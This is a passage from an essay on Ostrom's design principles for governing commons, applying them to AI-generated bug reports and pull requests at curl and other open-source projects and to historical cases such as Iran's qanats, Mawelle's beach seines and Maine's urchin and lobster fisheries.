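Ostrom drew the principles from a handful of cases, so they needed testing on others. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies that bore on the principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies were more critical, averaging 2.33, while the other 82 averaged about 3.9.

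They also took 77 cases from these studies and recorded whether each had succeeded and which principles were present. For this they split three of the principles in two, which gave eleven features. If an author didn't mention a feature, they left it blank, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Feature | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
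| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors who are, or answer to, the users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick and cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
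| Right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested levels | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every feature was more common among the successes than among the failures. The gap was widest for monitors who are users or answer to them, though this comparison includes only nine failures. It was narrowest for nested levels, the only feature whose gap was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This principle has the weakest support in the table, but it matters most for a resource with users all over the world.

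Cox and colleagues tested the features one at a time, so they couldn't tell whether the features depend on one another. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the same cases (25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries). Their stricter definition of success required that the resource had not deteriorated and that the users had no serious problems of conflict or trust. Successful cases had 8.7 of the eleven features on average, and unsuccessful ones 4.3. Baggio and colleagues write that every case with ten or eleven features succeeded, but a breakdown in the same article gives cases with more than nine a success rate of 86 per cent in irrigation and 83 per cent in forestry.

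Baggio and colleagues used qualitative comparative analysis to find out which combinations of features mattered. This method treats each case as a list of yes-or-no answers and looks for the sets of answers that go with an outcome. It needs complete lists, and only 27 of the 69 cases had one. Among those 27, four different combinations led to success, and each contained most of the eleven features. When the researchers filled the gaps in the other cases, first assuming that every unrecorded feature was absent and then that it was present, the successful combinations changed, and no exact combination held up. The importance of rules that fit local conditions and of benefits in proportion to contributions held up better. Both features were common in successes and rare in failures for all three kinds of resource. Clear boundaries around users seemed to matter more for resources that move, such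 as tuna, and monitoring seemed to matter more for those that stay in place, such as forests.

Since both teams used largely the same cases, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Ratajczyk, Brady and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges and opportunities in coding the commons*, describe how hard the second round of coding was. Cox and colleagues had not published their criteria for including a case or for dividing a long regional study into several cases, and a case could be a single paragraph. Some case studies described the users' relations in detail but not the state of the resource, or the reverse, which made it hard to judge whether the case had succeeded. The second team generally assigned three coders to each case, but some of its answers still differed from the first team's. The gaps in the information were largest for fisheries, where the coders couldn't tell in 13 of the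 20 cases whether the monitors were accountable to the users.

### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that lessons from villages apply at much larger scales. Cox and colleagues think several principles, such as proportional costs and nested levels, could plausibly work there, but they concede that they didn't test this. Ostrom compared successes with failures, and the later datasets contain dozens more failures, so the related charge that she looked only at successes is weaker. Still, all of these studies probably miss villages whose rules collapsed before any researcher arrived. Lasting is also a modest standard of success. Maass and Anderson rated Valencia's canal system the least efficient of the Spanish systems they compared, though its farmers still came out ahead.

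A commons can also last for centuries while serving some of its members much better than others. Törbel's winter rule gives the most summer grass to whoever can store the most hay. In Alicante, another of Ostrom's lasting Spanish cases, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63 per cent of the farms were smaller than one hectare. Ostrom knew that powerful people who gain from a bad arrangement may block reform, but none of the eight principles requires an equal vote. Other critics warn that participation may exist on paper while local elites or officials make the decisions. Cox and colleagues reply that this objection applies only to sham participation. That is fair, but they coded each case according to its author's own statements, so if an author mistook a sham assembly for a real one, their coding would repeat the mistake.

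The principles may accompany success without causing it. In 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Cox and colleagues report this result alongside two others in which guards were associated with healthier forests or better cooperation. Experiments can separate cause from effect by assigning monitoring to communities at random, which case comparisons can't do. The principles and success may also share a cause. Singleton and Taylor argue that Ostrom's successful groups were each a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", which would explain both why they looked after the resource and why they could set up courts and guards. If they are right, giving the same courts and guards to strangers might achieve little.

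The principles are also easy to misuse as a checklist. Cox and colleagues titled an earlier version of their review *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (2009), and Baggio and colleagues say that treating the principles as a cure-all goes against Ostrom's own warnings. An official who imposes a standard set of rules can easily break the principle that rules should fit local conditions. The municipality of Dhulikhel in Nepal, for example, banned all harvesting in a forest where villagers had always gathered leaf litter and fallen twigs. Few people complied, and the forest came under heavy pressure. Some groups also manage well without one of the principles, or with a loose version of it. Herders in the African Sahel share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, and villagers in one district of Zimbabwe preferred long discussions to penalties. Cox and colleagues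 conclude that the principles should be read as making success more likely, not certain.

### What the principles take for granted

In Törbel, hired herdsmen tended the owners' cows in summer. The system worked because everyone could count the animals and knew whose they were. Much of what the design principles depend on already existed in a village without anyone having to arrange it. People knew one another, could see what their neighbours took and would meet them again next year. Some of these conditions may be missing when AI systems act for people.

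| Principle | What it presupposes | What AI delegation puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Users whom others can identify | An agent may not reveal whom it works for, and one person can run hundreds |
| Local fit and fair shares | A take and a contribution that people can measure | Users may not know how much their agents take |
| A say in the rules | Users who notice trouble and turn up | Users see only the result, and the AI's developer sets much of its behaviour |
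| Accountable monitoring | Use that others can see cheaply | Machine-written work can pass for a person's own |
| Graduated sanctions | Repeated contact and a record of past offences | A blocked agent can return under a new name, and its user may never feel the penalty |
| Dispute settlement | Parties who can explain themselves | It may be unclear whether the user or the developer should answer |
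| Right to organise | An authority that can recognise the group | Little, except that users in many countries have no single government to ask |
| Nested levels | Small working groups to build on | People who deal with a resource only through agents may never form such groups |

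## Describing a case with the IAD and SES frameworks

Case studies of commons are hard to compare when researchers have recorded different facts. Ostrom's two frameworks list what to record so that cases as different as a Turkish fishery and a Spanish canal can be compared. The IAD (Institutional Analysis and Development) framework deals mainly with rules and the choices people face under them. The SES (social-ecological systems) framework adds detail about the resource, and McGinnis and Ostrom (2014), in *Social-ecological system framework*, present it as a vocabulary that researchers from different disciplines can share.

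Neither framework predicts anything. A hospital's admission form records temperature and recent travel, but the doctor still needs to know about diseases to make a diagnosis. An analyst likewise needs a theory to pick out which recorded facts matter, and a model such as the appropriation game to work out exact consequences.

### The IAD framework

An analyst starts with the resource, the community and the rules in use, meaning the rules people actually follow rather than the written ones. In an irrigation system, water reaches the head of the channel first, so farmers at the tail depend on those upstream. The analyst also considers how many farmers there are, how much they have in common and whether they expect to meet again.

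These facts shape the action situation, where people in particular roles make choices that together produce an outcome. A farmer in Valencia whose turn it is to irrigate, the neighbour waiting downstream and the guard on the canal are all in one action situation. The analyst notes what each may do, what each knows and what each stands to gain or lose. The analyst then judges the outcomes, such as a watered field or a quarrel, by stated criteria including efficiency, fairness, accountability and whether the resource lasts. Outcomes also affect the next round, since users may change a rule after a bad season.

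Ostrom sorted the rules into seven types.

| Rule type | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Which roles exist | Valencia's canals have farmers, guards and syndics |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave a role, and how | Törbel's rights-holders decide whether to admit a newcomer |
| Choice | What a person in a role may, must or must not do | A Törbel farmer may send up only the cows he can feed over winter |
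| Aggregation | How people's choices combine into a decision | The syndics judge a dispute together, without the syndic of the canal concerned |
| Information | What people may or must reveal, and to whom | Valencia's water court sits in public |
| Payoff | Which rewards and penalties follow | The official who fines a Törbel farmer keeps half the fine |
| Scope | Which outcomes are allowed | A government sets a ceiling on a fishery's total catch |

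Sorting rules in this way helps explain why one failed. *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems* (Ostrom, 2009) describes how Canada capped the total catch off its west coast. Fishers dumped unwanted fish and misreported their catches, and in 1995 the government closed the fishery for bottom-dwelling fish. It reopened the fishery with more than 50 separate sectors, quotas that fishers could trade and a neutral observer on every ship. The cap was a scope rule that failed when nobody could check what each boat caught, and the observers supplied the missing information.

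Rules also operate at three levels. Operational rules govern daily use, such as whose turn it is to open a gate. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules and how. Constitutional rules determine who may make the collective-choice rules, as when Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over local fishing arrangements.

### The SES framework

Ostrom divided a case into four main parts: the resource system (a fishery), the resource units (the lobsters), the users and the governance system. The wider economy and politics, along with neighbouring ecosystems, form their setting. The parts affect one another through interactions such as harvesting, conflict and lobbying, which lead to outcomes. She listed 53 variables under these headings, and field researchers had often linked ten of them to whether users organise themselves.

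| Variable | When users are more likely to organise |
|---|---|
| Size of the resource | It is moderate; a vast forest is costly to watch and a tiny one yields too little |
| Productivity | Users can see some scarcity, but the resource isn't exhausted |
| Predictability | Users can estimate what a new rule would do |
| Mobility of the units | The units stay put, as trees do |
| Number of users | There are few, unless the work of monitoring needs many hands |
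| Leadership | Some users can organise others and have their respect |
| Norms | Users share standards of conduct and trust one another to keep agreements |
| Knowledge | Users understand the resource and how they affect one another |
| Importance | Users live off the resource or value it highly |
| Collective-choice rules | Users may make and enforce some of their own rules |

The reasoning behind the list is that people organise when most of them, and their leaders, expect the benefits of better rules to outweigh the burden of making and enforcing them. The effect of each variable depends on the others, so an analyst can't simply count favourable answers.

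### Reviewers' time at curl

curl is free software for moving data across networks. Tens of billions of copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and a small team of maintainers, led by Daniel Stenberg, looks after it. Anyone can send the team a report of a security flaw. The scarce resource is the maintainers' time, since an hour spent on one report is an hour lost to everything else.

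A person whose AI agent has found something odd in the code can report it with almost no effort. The team then has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and, if it is real, fix it and write a public advisory. Stenberg argues that the team can't ignore reports without letting down curl's users. Until January 2026 the project also ran a bug bounty, which paid people for finding real flaws.

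The early trouble came from worthless reports. LWN, a free software news site, lists what Stenberg tried. He added a form requiring reporters to declare any use of AI, which is an information rule. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. He banned offenders, a boundary rule, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming, a payoff rule, had some effect, but not enough.

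The form failed because a maintainer may suspect that an AI wrote a report but can rarely prove it. Fishers can face a similar problem. Ostrom notes that lobster fishers can easily enforce a ban on catching egg-bearing females, because the eggs hang visibly from the belly. The same ban is harder to enforce for fish, which carry their eggs inside.

At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for security reports. The number of reports dropped sharply, but the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg therefore couldn't say how much of the drop was due to ending payments. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

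By late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes, and they were far better than before. On one Thursday that month, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier. Posting as bagder (2026), Stenberg attributed the improvement to tools rather than to the end of the bounty, which might have driven away people looking for quick money. He answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), he reported that maintainers of many other projects had told him they saw the same trend.

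So a pollution problem had become one of overuse. Made-up reports had wasted the team's time, and now there were too many real ones, which did deserve attention. Throughout July the maintainers accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts, a choice rule that Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that during the break they reviewed waiting pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and remembered why they enjoyed the work. This is fairly direct evidence that security reports had been crowding out other contributions. Nobody bought a support contract to get round the closure. Stenberg couldn't yet say whether attackers had gained from the closure.

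The closure gave the team a rest but didn't reduce the flow of reports for long. The September release fixed nine security flaws, by Stenberg's (2026) count, and October's fixed 24, as he reported in *curl 8.23.0*. Since 26 October, reporters have had to file all but the most serious flaws in public, where anyone can help to judge and fix them. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work under this information rule, though he doesn't expect it to reduce the work on each report and accepts that it gives attackers a little more time.

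The maintainers made all these changes themselves, which is what freedom at the collective-choice level means. They have less freedom where a wider body sets the rules. The CVE Program, which gives publicly known security flaws their identification numbers, lets the maintainers assign numbers for curl. But Stenberg says they can't dismiss every minor flaw, because a reporter could appeal and somebody else would issue the number. One such appeal ran from 10 February to 24 June, and the maintainers had to explain the same decision three times before the programme upheld their decision.

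curl's maintainers look well placed to organise on Ostrom's ten variables. They are few, they have a respected leader, and they notice every working day that their time is scarce. The people who send reports look poorly placed, because most have never contacted the project before, many use pseudonyms, and they couldn't see how long the queue was while reports were private. As a result, the maintainers make the rules for how their time is used, and most reporters have no part in making them. In Törbel, by contrast, the farmers who limited the number of cows had to keep to the limit themselves.

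### Restrictions on outside code

AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026, according to a company figure cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). That paper reviews 50 documents on how projects and companies are responding. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analyses 33,707 pull requests opened by agents. Maintainers merged 28.3 per cent almost at once, but agents often abandoned a pull request when a reviewer's feedback called for judgement, which wasted the reviewer's time.

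Treude and Baltes found that restricting contributions was the response that projects had most often adopted.

| Who changed the rule | What changed | Rule type |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybird, a web browser | Only maintainers may add code | Boundary |
| Ghostty, a terminal program | Pull requests close automatically unless a maintainer has vouched for the sender | Boundary |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No code from outsiders | Boundary |
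| Rust, a programming language | AI-written changes need disclosure and prior agreement, and must be noncritical | Information, choice, scope |
| LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers | AI-assisted changes need a label; agents may not act without human approval | Information, choice |
| Linux kernel | AI-assisted changes should carry a label | Information |
| GitHub | Projects may cap outsiders' open pull requests | Choice |

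Ladybird's founder, Andreas Kling, gave his reasons in June. In a passage that Willison quotes, he argued that a large patch used to be a reasonable sign of good faith because it took a lot of work, but that it no longer is. Outsiders can still report bugs and test websites.

Little is known about whether these rules help. None of the measurements in Treude and Baltes's 50 documents tested whether a new arrangement improves review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research linking AI policies to more disclosure and more extensive exchanges during review. This is only a correlation, and longer exchanges may take more of the time the policies were meant to protect. *On Autopilot?* (2026) puts the share of projects without guidelines for AI agents at 86.9 per cent.

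Closing a project to strangers could also reduce its future supply of reviewers. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which project owners watched newcomers' visible work before trusting them to change the code directly. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) concedes that many of his own team began by sending patches to projects they cared about. A less strict boundary rule might admit anyone who takes part in the review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Respondents did not consider AI authorship alone a reason for rejection, and they judged newcomers more by visible participation in the current review than by profile reputation. However, these were questionnaire answers, and reviewers with many pull requests waiting might be less patient.

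### Where the frameworks strain

In a village commons, a person who holds a position usually also belongs to the community, with a reputation to protect and a say in the rules. An AI agent can hold a position without being a member of the community. Some agents write code and others review it. When agents do both for the same pull request, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls it "closed-loop AI review", though people may have reviewed it as well. curl's maintainers use AI reviewers alongside human ones, and Stenberg says the software is better for it. But an AI reviewer has no vote on the project's rules and loses nothing if the maintainers ban its account. When a human reviewer corrects an agent's code and the agent's user never reads the comments, the project gets at most a better patch, because no newcomer learns from the review.

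The model's developer is even harder to place. Through training and default settings, a company influences whether its coding agent discloses AI authorship, follows a project's written instructions or keeps trying after a refusal. Those decisions work much like information and choice rules, and they affect thousands of projects the company never looks at. Yet the company doesn't take part in a project's decisions at any of the three levels, and maintainers have no say in what the company decides. The SES list treats the technology that users employ as an attribute of the users, like the size of a net. A net maker can't change every net at sea overnight, but something close to that happened at curl in the spring of 2026, when better tools changed the whole stream of reports.

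A developer can also be a user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran its own scanner on curl's code and submitted 45 findings. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the maintainers confirmed five as security flaws and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. Each finding took up reviewers' time, but most also led to better software. A good bug report therefore belongs under both harvesting and investment, which are separate entries in Ostrom's list.

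An analyst describing such a case should therefore record several things that the standard lists leave out. These include whom each account acts for and how many agents that person runs, because the number of accounts may differ greatly from the number of users. The analyst should also record how long a contribution takes to produce compared with how long it takes to review, and whether a ban or a reviewer's comment ever reaches a human.

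A case description also needs dates for the project's rule changes and for the release of new models. Without them, a reader of curl's figures could credit the end of the bounty with an improvement that came from better tools. Treude and Baltes warn that GitHub's data interface gives a project's current settings but not when they changed. They add that developers now review some code in conversations with an agent, which leave no comments on the pull request. The analytics company Faros AI reported a 31.3 per cent rise in pull requests merged without review as its customers used more AI, but part of that rise could be pull requests that were reviewed where the company wasn't counting.

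## When new technology broke local commons

curl's maintainers changed their rules several times in 2026 as better tools sent them more reports. Villages that share water or fish have also faced sudden jumps in the power to take, sometimes after generations of successful management. Most of them had less freedom to respond.

### Pumps beside the qanats

Iranians have relied since ancient times on qanats, gently sloping tunnels that carry groundwater to villages by gravity alone. When the water table drops, less water flows out, so nobody can drain an aquifer (the ground layer that holds the water) through a qanat. Villagers had to share the flow and maintain the tunnel, but they hardly needed a rule to limit the total amount of water taken.

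Motor pumps removed that natural limit. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, people nearly always dug pump wells close to existing qanats, so both drew on the same water and the water table fell. Between 1954 and 1977 the number of qanats fell only from about 21,060 to about 18,000, but the average output of the remaining ones fell faster. Labbaf Khaneiki and Nouhpisheh (2005) estimate that the total yield of qanats had halved over the previous half century, from about 18 billion cubic metres a year, and they blame the pumps. Big Bend Sentinel's *Our water matters Iran on verge of water bankruptcy* (2026) cites an estimate that Iranians have dug more than a million powered wells in 40 years, and reports that Iran has 32 of the world's 50 most overpumped aquifers.

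Deep wells first broke the natural cap on how much water people could take, and with it the boundaries on who could take it, because a well owner could draw a qanat's water without belonging to the group that shared it. Repairing the tunnel doesn't solve this. Iran Daily reports that restoration is especially difficult where deep wells still run nearby.

Pumps were one of several causes of the qanats' decline. On the Mashhad plain in north-eastern Iran, only 5.59 per cent of the qanat shafts that existed in 1961 were intact in 2021. *Anthropogenic decline of ancient sustainable water systems* attributes 43 per cent of the destruction to farming and 32 per cent to urban growth, and adds that young people had lost interest in maintaining the tunnels. Habashiani (2011) describes the switch to deep wells as part of the Shah's land reform, when new cooperatives were meant to replace the village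 work teams, called boneh.

Elsewhere, people with pumps have managed to limit themselves. In several basins around Los Angeles, lawyers had advised water companies to pump as much as they profitably could. The pumpers then formed voluntary associations, through which they first learned how much everyone was taking and how far salt water had spread. That led to court cases and enforceable limits. Ostrom stresses that they moved in small, cheap steps, and that California paid a third of the cost of such litigation. In the nearby Mojave area, one agency tried to settle water rights for a whole region at once, though residents disagreed about whether the region was a single basin. The agency went to court in 1966 and suspended the case in 1974 without having secured a limit on pumping.

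### Trawlers at Bodrum

Bodrum, about 400 kilometres west of Alanya, had a successful inshore fishery until the 1970s. Turkish law kept trawlers at least three miles from the coast, which left the inshore fish to small boats. Then the government encouraged some Bodrum fishers to build trawlers and rarely enforced the three-mile limit. The first trawlers made good money, others followed, and eventually the fleet was losing money. The total catch stayed about the same, but each boat had to work much harder for its share. *Making the Commons Work* (Fikret Berkes, 1992) reports that by 1983 ten of the eleven trawlers were fishing elsewhere and the other had given up.

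The boundary failed first, because the state did little to enforce it. The ministry in charge of fishing rules had no enforcement officers, and the coast guard and rural police did little about the limit at Bodrum. The small-boat fishers could not close the fishery themselves, because the law opened the sea to all citizens and did not cap the number of licences. Their cooperative tried to mediate during the 1970s but had disappeared by 1983. By then trawlers were only part of the problem, because six groups were competing for the fish, including sport fishers and charter boats that had come with tourism.

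A different law applies to Turkish lagoons. SES Library, a collection of commons cases, describes a lagoon where the cooperative has exclusive rights to the fish, patrols the boundary and decides which technology its members may use. Patrols have since helped near Bodrum too. Neighboring Gökova Bay now has no-fishing zones and marine rangers, and the American Fisheries Society's *From Catastrophe to Recovery* reports record fishing incomes per vessel there.

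### More nets of the same kind at Mawelle

At Mawelle, in southern Sri Lanka, the main technology hardly changed. Fishers caught anchovies with beach seines, half-mile nets that took at least eight people to haul in. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the owners launched them in a fixed sequence that gave everyone a turn at the best place and time. The system worked well with about 20 nets, each divided into eight shares.

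Population growth gave families a reason to add nets before the market did. With 20 nets, a share in one net earned 1/160 of the catch. Two sons who split their father's share would get 1/320 each, but if one of them joined in building a twenty-first net, each would have a full share, worth 1/168. In 1933 the government registered 32 nets and limited the village to that number.

In the early 1940s a new road, an ice factory and a sales union opened the market for fresh fish. Villagers had previously eaten most of their catch or dried it for sale. Prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. Nylon nets and outboard motors reached Sri Lanka only in the early 1960s, and SAMUDRA Report's *Fishing in a Fuzzy Era* (2024) concludes that they did no serious harm to customary arrangements. Villages closer to markets also lost control of their fisheries sooner than Mawelle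 did, further evidence that market access did more damage than new gear.

The fishers knew what extra nets would do, so they petitioned the government agent in 1940, 1942, 1945 and 1946 to enforce the limit. The fourth time, he agreed to a cap of 77 nets, which mostly held until 1964. That year an entrepreneur named David Mahattea got permission to add more through his member of parliament. A rival faction got the same permission through the opposition party, and between them they added 24 nets to the existing 84.

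The other fishers found a way to keep the new nets from getting a turn. One family owned shares in both net 1 and net 84, so when its turn came to launch net 84, it launched net 1 instead, which restarted the sequence. This worked twice. In 1966 Mahattea's side launched net 85 at the same moment, a brawl broke out at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets kept their places.

State recognition of the villagers' rules failed first at Mawelle. The government wrote the rotation into law in 1933, which took away the villagers' right to change it, and officials then let well-connected people evade the limit on nets. The rotation kept working, and the anthropologist Paul Alexander, who lived there for two years, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was. But by 1971 the average net was used only seven times a year.

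### Roving bandits on the coast of Maine

Mahattea at least had to fish the same beach the next year, whereas mobile fleets and buyers can exhaust one stock and move on to the next. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) argue that such exploitation can deplete stocks faster than regulators can respond. Better harvesting and transport make this worse, according to the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of “Roving Bandits” to Local Fisheries*.

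Sea urchins are a well-documented example. Their roe is a delicacy in Japan, and after Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, its buyers turned to ever more distant coasts. They reached Maine in 1987, as Johnson, Wilson and colleagues describe in *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*. Maine had recorded no urchin landings in the previous two years, but fishers landed 1.4 million pounds that year and about 42 million in 1993. By 1994, nearly 3,000 licensed divers and draggers were at work. The state required permits from 1992, stopped issuing new licences in 1994 and set up an advisory council of fishers and scientists in 1996. The catch continued to fall, reaching 1.45 million pounds in 2009.

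The rules didn't fit the way urchins live. When divers clear the top of an underwater ledge, urchins climb up from deeper water to feed and are ready to harvest in a month or two. A careful diver could leave the small ones and come back, but another diver might get there first. The state divided the coast into two zones, each at least a hundred miles long, and any licensed diver could work any ledge within a zone. So each ledge was still open access, even though the fishery had licences, seasons and a council. Stripped ledges may not recover, because kelp grows back and shelters crabs that eat young urchins. This account relies mainly on interviews with four fishermen, a buyer and two government scientists, though all the fishermen had known the fishery since the boom began.

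Maine had no long-standing rules for urchins when the buyers came. Berkes and colleagues consider this the main danger. In passages excerpted in *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), they say a small stock may vanish before anyone notices the problem, so limits must already be in place.

### Planting by decree in Bali

If Balinese rice farmers all plant at once, they all need water in the same weeks, but if they plant at scattered times, pests can always find a growing crop nearby. The farmers belong to about 1,200 irrigation societies called subaks. Eco-Business' *Bali’s water temple priests guide a sustainable rice production system* describes how they set planting dates with the priests of water temples so that blocks of fields lay flooded or fallow in turn. *Blind Beliefs* adds that farmers met monthly at the temples to compare harvests and pests, and that a subak could fine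 members for stealing water.

In the early 1970s the Green Revolution, a programme that introduced high-yielding crops, reached the island. According to SESYNC's *The Blind Spot in the Green Revolution* (2013), farmers had to plant the new rice continuously instead of following the temple schedules. Severe pest outbreaks followed. The match between rules and resource failed first, because the government had replaced a schedule it did not understand. The anthropologist J. Stephen Lansing, quoted in *SBE Nuggets*, wrote that the temples' powers were "entirely invisible" to the planners.

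Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer built a computer model of the rivers, pests and planting dates. In the model, the temples' schedules gave high yields with few pests for both old and new rice. The two researchers took a Macintosh to a temple and demonstrated the model to priests, scientists and officials, as Hinduism Today's *Bali’s Water Temples Rescued by Computers* (1989) reported. Farmers began to return to the temples' planting cycles, while scientists looked for ways to fit parts of the Green Revolution into them. The return was easier because farmers had kept up the temple ceremonies.

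*The Functional Role of Balinese Water Temples* (Lansing and de Vet, 2012) calls the episode a real-world test of the model. The test was rough because the rice varieties and planting dates changed together. The paper was also a reply to critics who dispute the temples' role.

### Why the lobster fishery held

Maine's lobster fishers work the same coast as the urchin divers, and they adopted new equipment without ruining their fishery. In 1973 most of their traps were wooden. According to Island Institute's *Fisheries from 1973 to 2023*, the Coast Guard went from town to town that year introducing Loran C, a radio navigation system, and advertisements for wire traps appeared in 1977.

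A newcomer with a better boat still needed the acceptance of the people already fishing. *Capturing the Commons* explains that a lobster fisher needs a state licence and the approval of the group, or "gang", that fishes from a harbour. Members may fish only in their gang's territory, and repeat trespassers have their gear destroyed. Destroying gear is illegal and sometimes unfair, but it let local fishers keep control over who could enter.

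The most important state rules also depend on the lobster rather than the gear that catches it. Fishers must throw back any lobster that is too small, too large or carrying eggs, whether they use wire traps or wooden ones. The state allows only traps, so it never had to adapt these rules to trawling.

These habits took a long time to form. In *Rational choice, culture change, and fisheries management in the gulf of Maine*, Acheson (2002) describes a conservation ethic that grew over 70 years as laws, rising catches and changing ideas reinforced one another. In the region's fishery for cod and other bottom-dwelling fish, he found that technology, biology and top-down management all worked against effective rules.

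Rising catches make rules easier to accept, so the lobster fishery has not had the hardest test. Its territories were also weaker offshore. *Confounding the Goals of Management* (Acheson 2001) found that when the legislature and local councils began limiting traps in 1995, fishers responded in ways that frustrated the managers' aims.

### Time to change the rules

| Case | What increased the take | How fast | When limits came |
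|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's qanats | Motor pumps | Qanat output halved in about 50 years | Deep wells still run beside many qanats |
| Bodrum | Trawlers with state backing | Within about ten years | The old limit went unenforced |
| Mawelle | A road, ice and higher prices | Nets more than doubled in 12 years | After six years of petitions, then undone |
| Maine urchins | Buyers supplying Japan | Six years from first boom landings to peak | First permits after five years, council after nine |
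| Bali | Compulsory continuous planting | Pest outbreaks soon followed | Return to temple schedules after about 15 years |
| Maine lobster | Navigation aids and wire traps | Gradually, from the 1970s | Size limits and territories already existed |

Speed alone doesn't explain these outcomes. Iran had decades to respond and still lost half of its qanat water. Mawelle's fishers sent their first petition while prices were still rising, and Bali's farmers already had monthly meetings where they could have changed the planting dates. The government caused the delay in both places, so the authority to make and enforce their own rules would have helped the fishers and farmers more than extra time.

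These histories are better evidence of how institutions break than of how often they break. Berkes says his Turkish cases were not chosen at random, and researchers have less reason to visit a village that adopted a new net without trouble. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* finds that knowledge is strongest for small-scale cases with long records. Several pressures also usually arrived together. FAO, for example, blames the decline of customary fishing rights jointly on population growth, new technology and commercialisation.

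### What carries over to AI delegation

The qanats are the closest parallel to AI delegation. Gravity limited the total amount of water villagers could take, so they didn't need a rule to cap it. The effort of writing job applications and software patches similarly limited how many people submitted. Now that AI has removed most of that effort, recruiters and maintainers may have no rule ready, because they never needed one.

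Users are also farther from the resource, and new ones can arrive faster. Diners in Tokyo never saw the Maine ledges where their urchins were harvested, and a person whose agent files a bug report may never see the queue it joins. A beach seine cost about three times an average household's yearly income, which must have slowed newcomers at Mawelle. Urchin divers needed much less equipment, and they arrived by the thousand within seven years. Someone with an AI subscription needs only a phone or a computer.

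The lobster fishery suggests choosing rules that still work when the tools change. A cap on each outsider's open pull requests applies whether a person or an agent wrote the code, though someone with many accounts can evade it. A rule about AI authorship, such as curl's disclosure form, is harder to enforce because the code may not show whether AI wrote it.

But a fishery has a location and units that people can count. Mawelle's fishers could see a new net on the beach, and a lobster fisher knows where his gang's territory ends. People can count web requests and journal submissions, but trust between strangers has no obvious unit, and the people who rely on it don't all meet in one place. Online communities can often change their rules much faster, though. In an afternoon, a website's owner can change what crawlers may fetch, whereas Mawelle's fishers spent six years getting a limit on nets.

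## Absentee owners, outsiders and hired agents

Mawelle's fishers held shares in the nets on their own beach, so a bad rule hurt the same people who petitioned against it. Many cattle in the African drylands now belong to people who live elsewhere, such as traders and officials who buy the animals and hire someone to take them to pasture. Researchers have studied such arrangements for decades and disagree about how much damage absent owners do.

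### Herds with owners in town

Baringo District in northern Kenya was known for poor pastures, and many observers blamed the herders who lived there. Peter Little's *Absentee herd owners and part-time pastoralists* (1985) draws on 18 months of data from 1980 and 1981 on ecology, grazing and land rights. Little identified three kinds of absentee owner (ranchers, livestock traders and townsmen) and suggested that they might be more to blame than the resident herders. As Fernandez-Gimenez summarises his argument in *Reconsidering the Role of Absentee Herd Owners* (1999), these investors had other income, so they worried little about the pasture's future and had little reason to follow customary grazing rules.

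The drought of 1979–80 makes his case harder to judge. *The Effects of Increased Crop Production on Livestock Investments* (Little, 1981) estimates that people in one part of the district lost about 60 per cent of their cattle in it. Drought damages pasture whoever owns the cattle. It also brings in absentee owners, because herders who have lost their animals can't afford to replace them and people with salaries can.

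In northern Côte d'Ivoire, Fulani cattle owners employed salaried herders. Thomas Bassett's case study, *Hired herders and herd management in Fulani Pastoralism* (1994), traces careless herding to struggles between owners and herders over the quality and control of the work. Cattle damaged farmers' crops, and after the conflicts that followed, Fulani herds were expelled from some of their favourite seasonal pastures. The expulsions penalised the owners, but presumably affected careful owners as well as careless ones.

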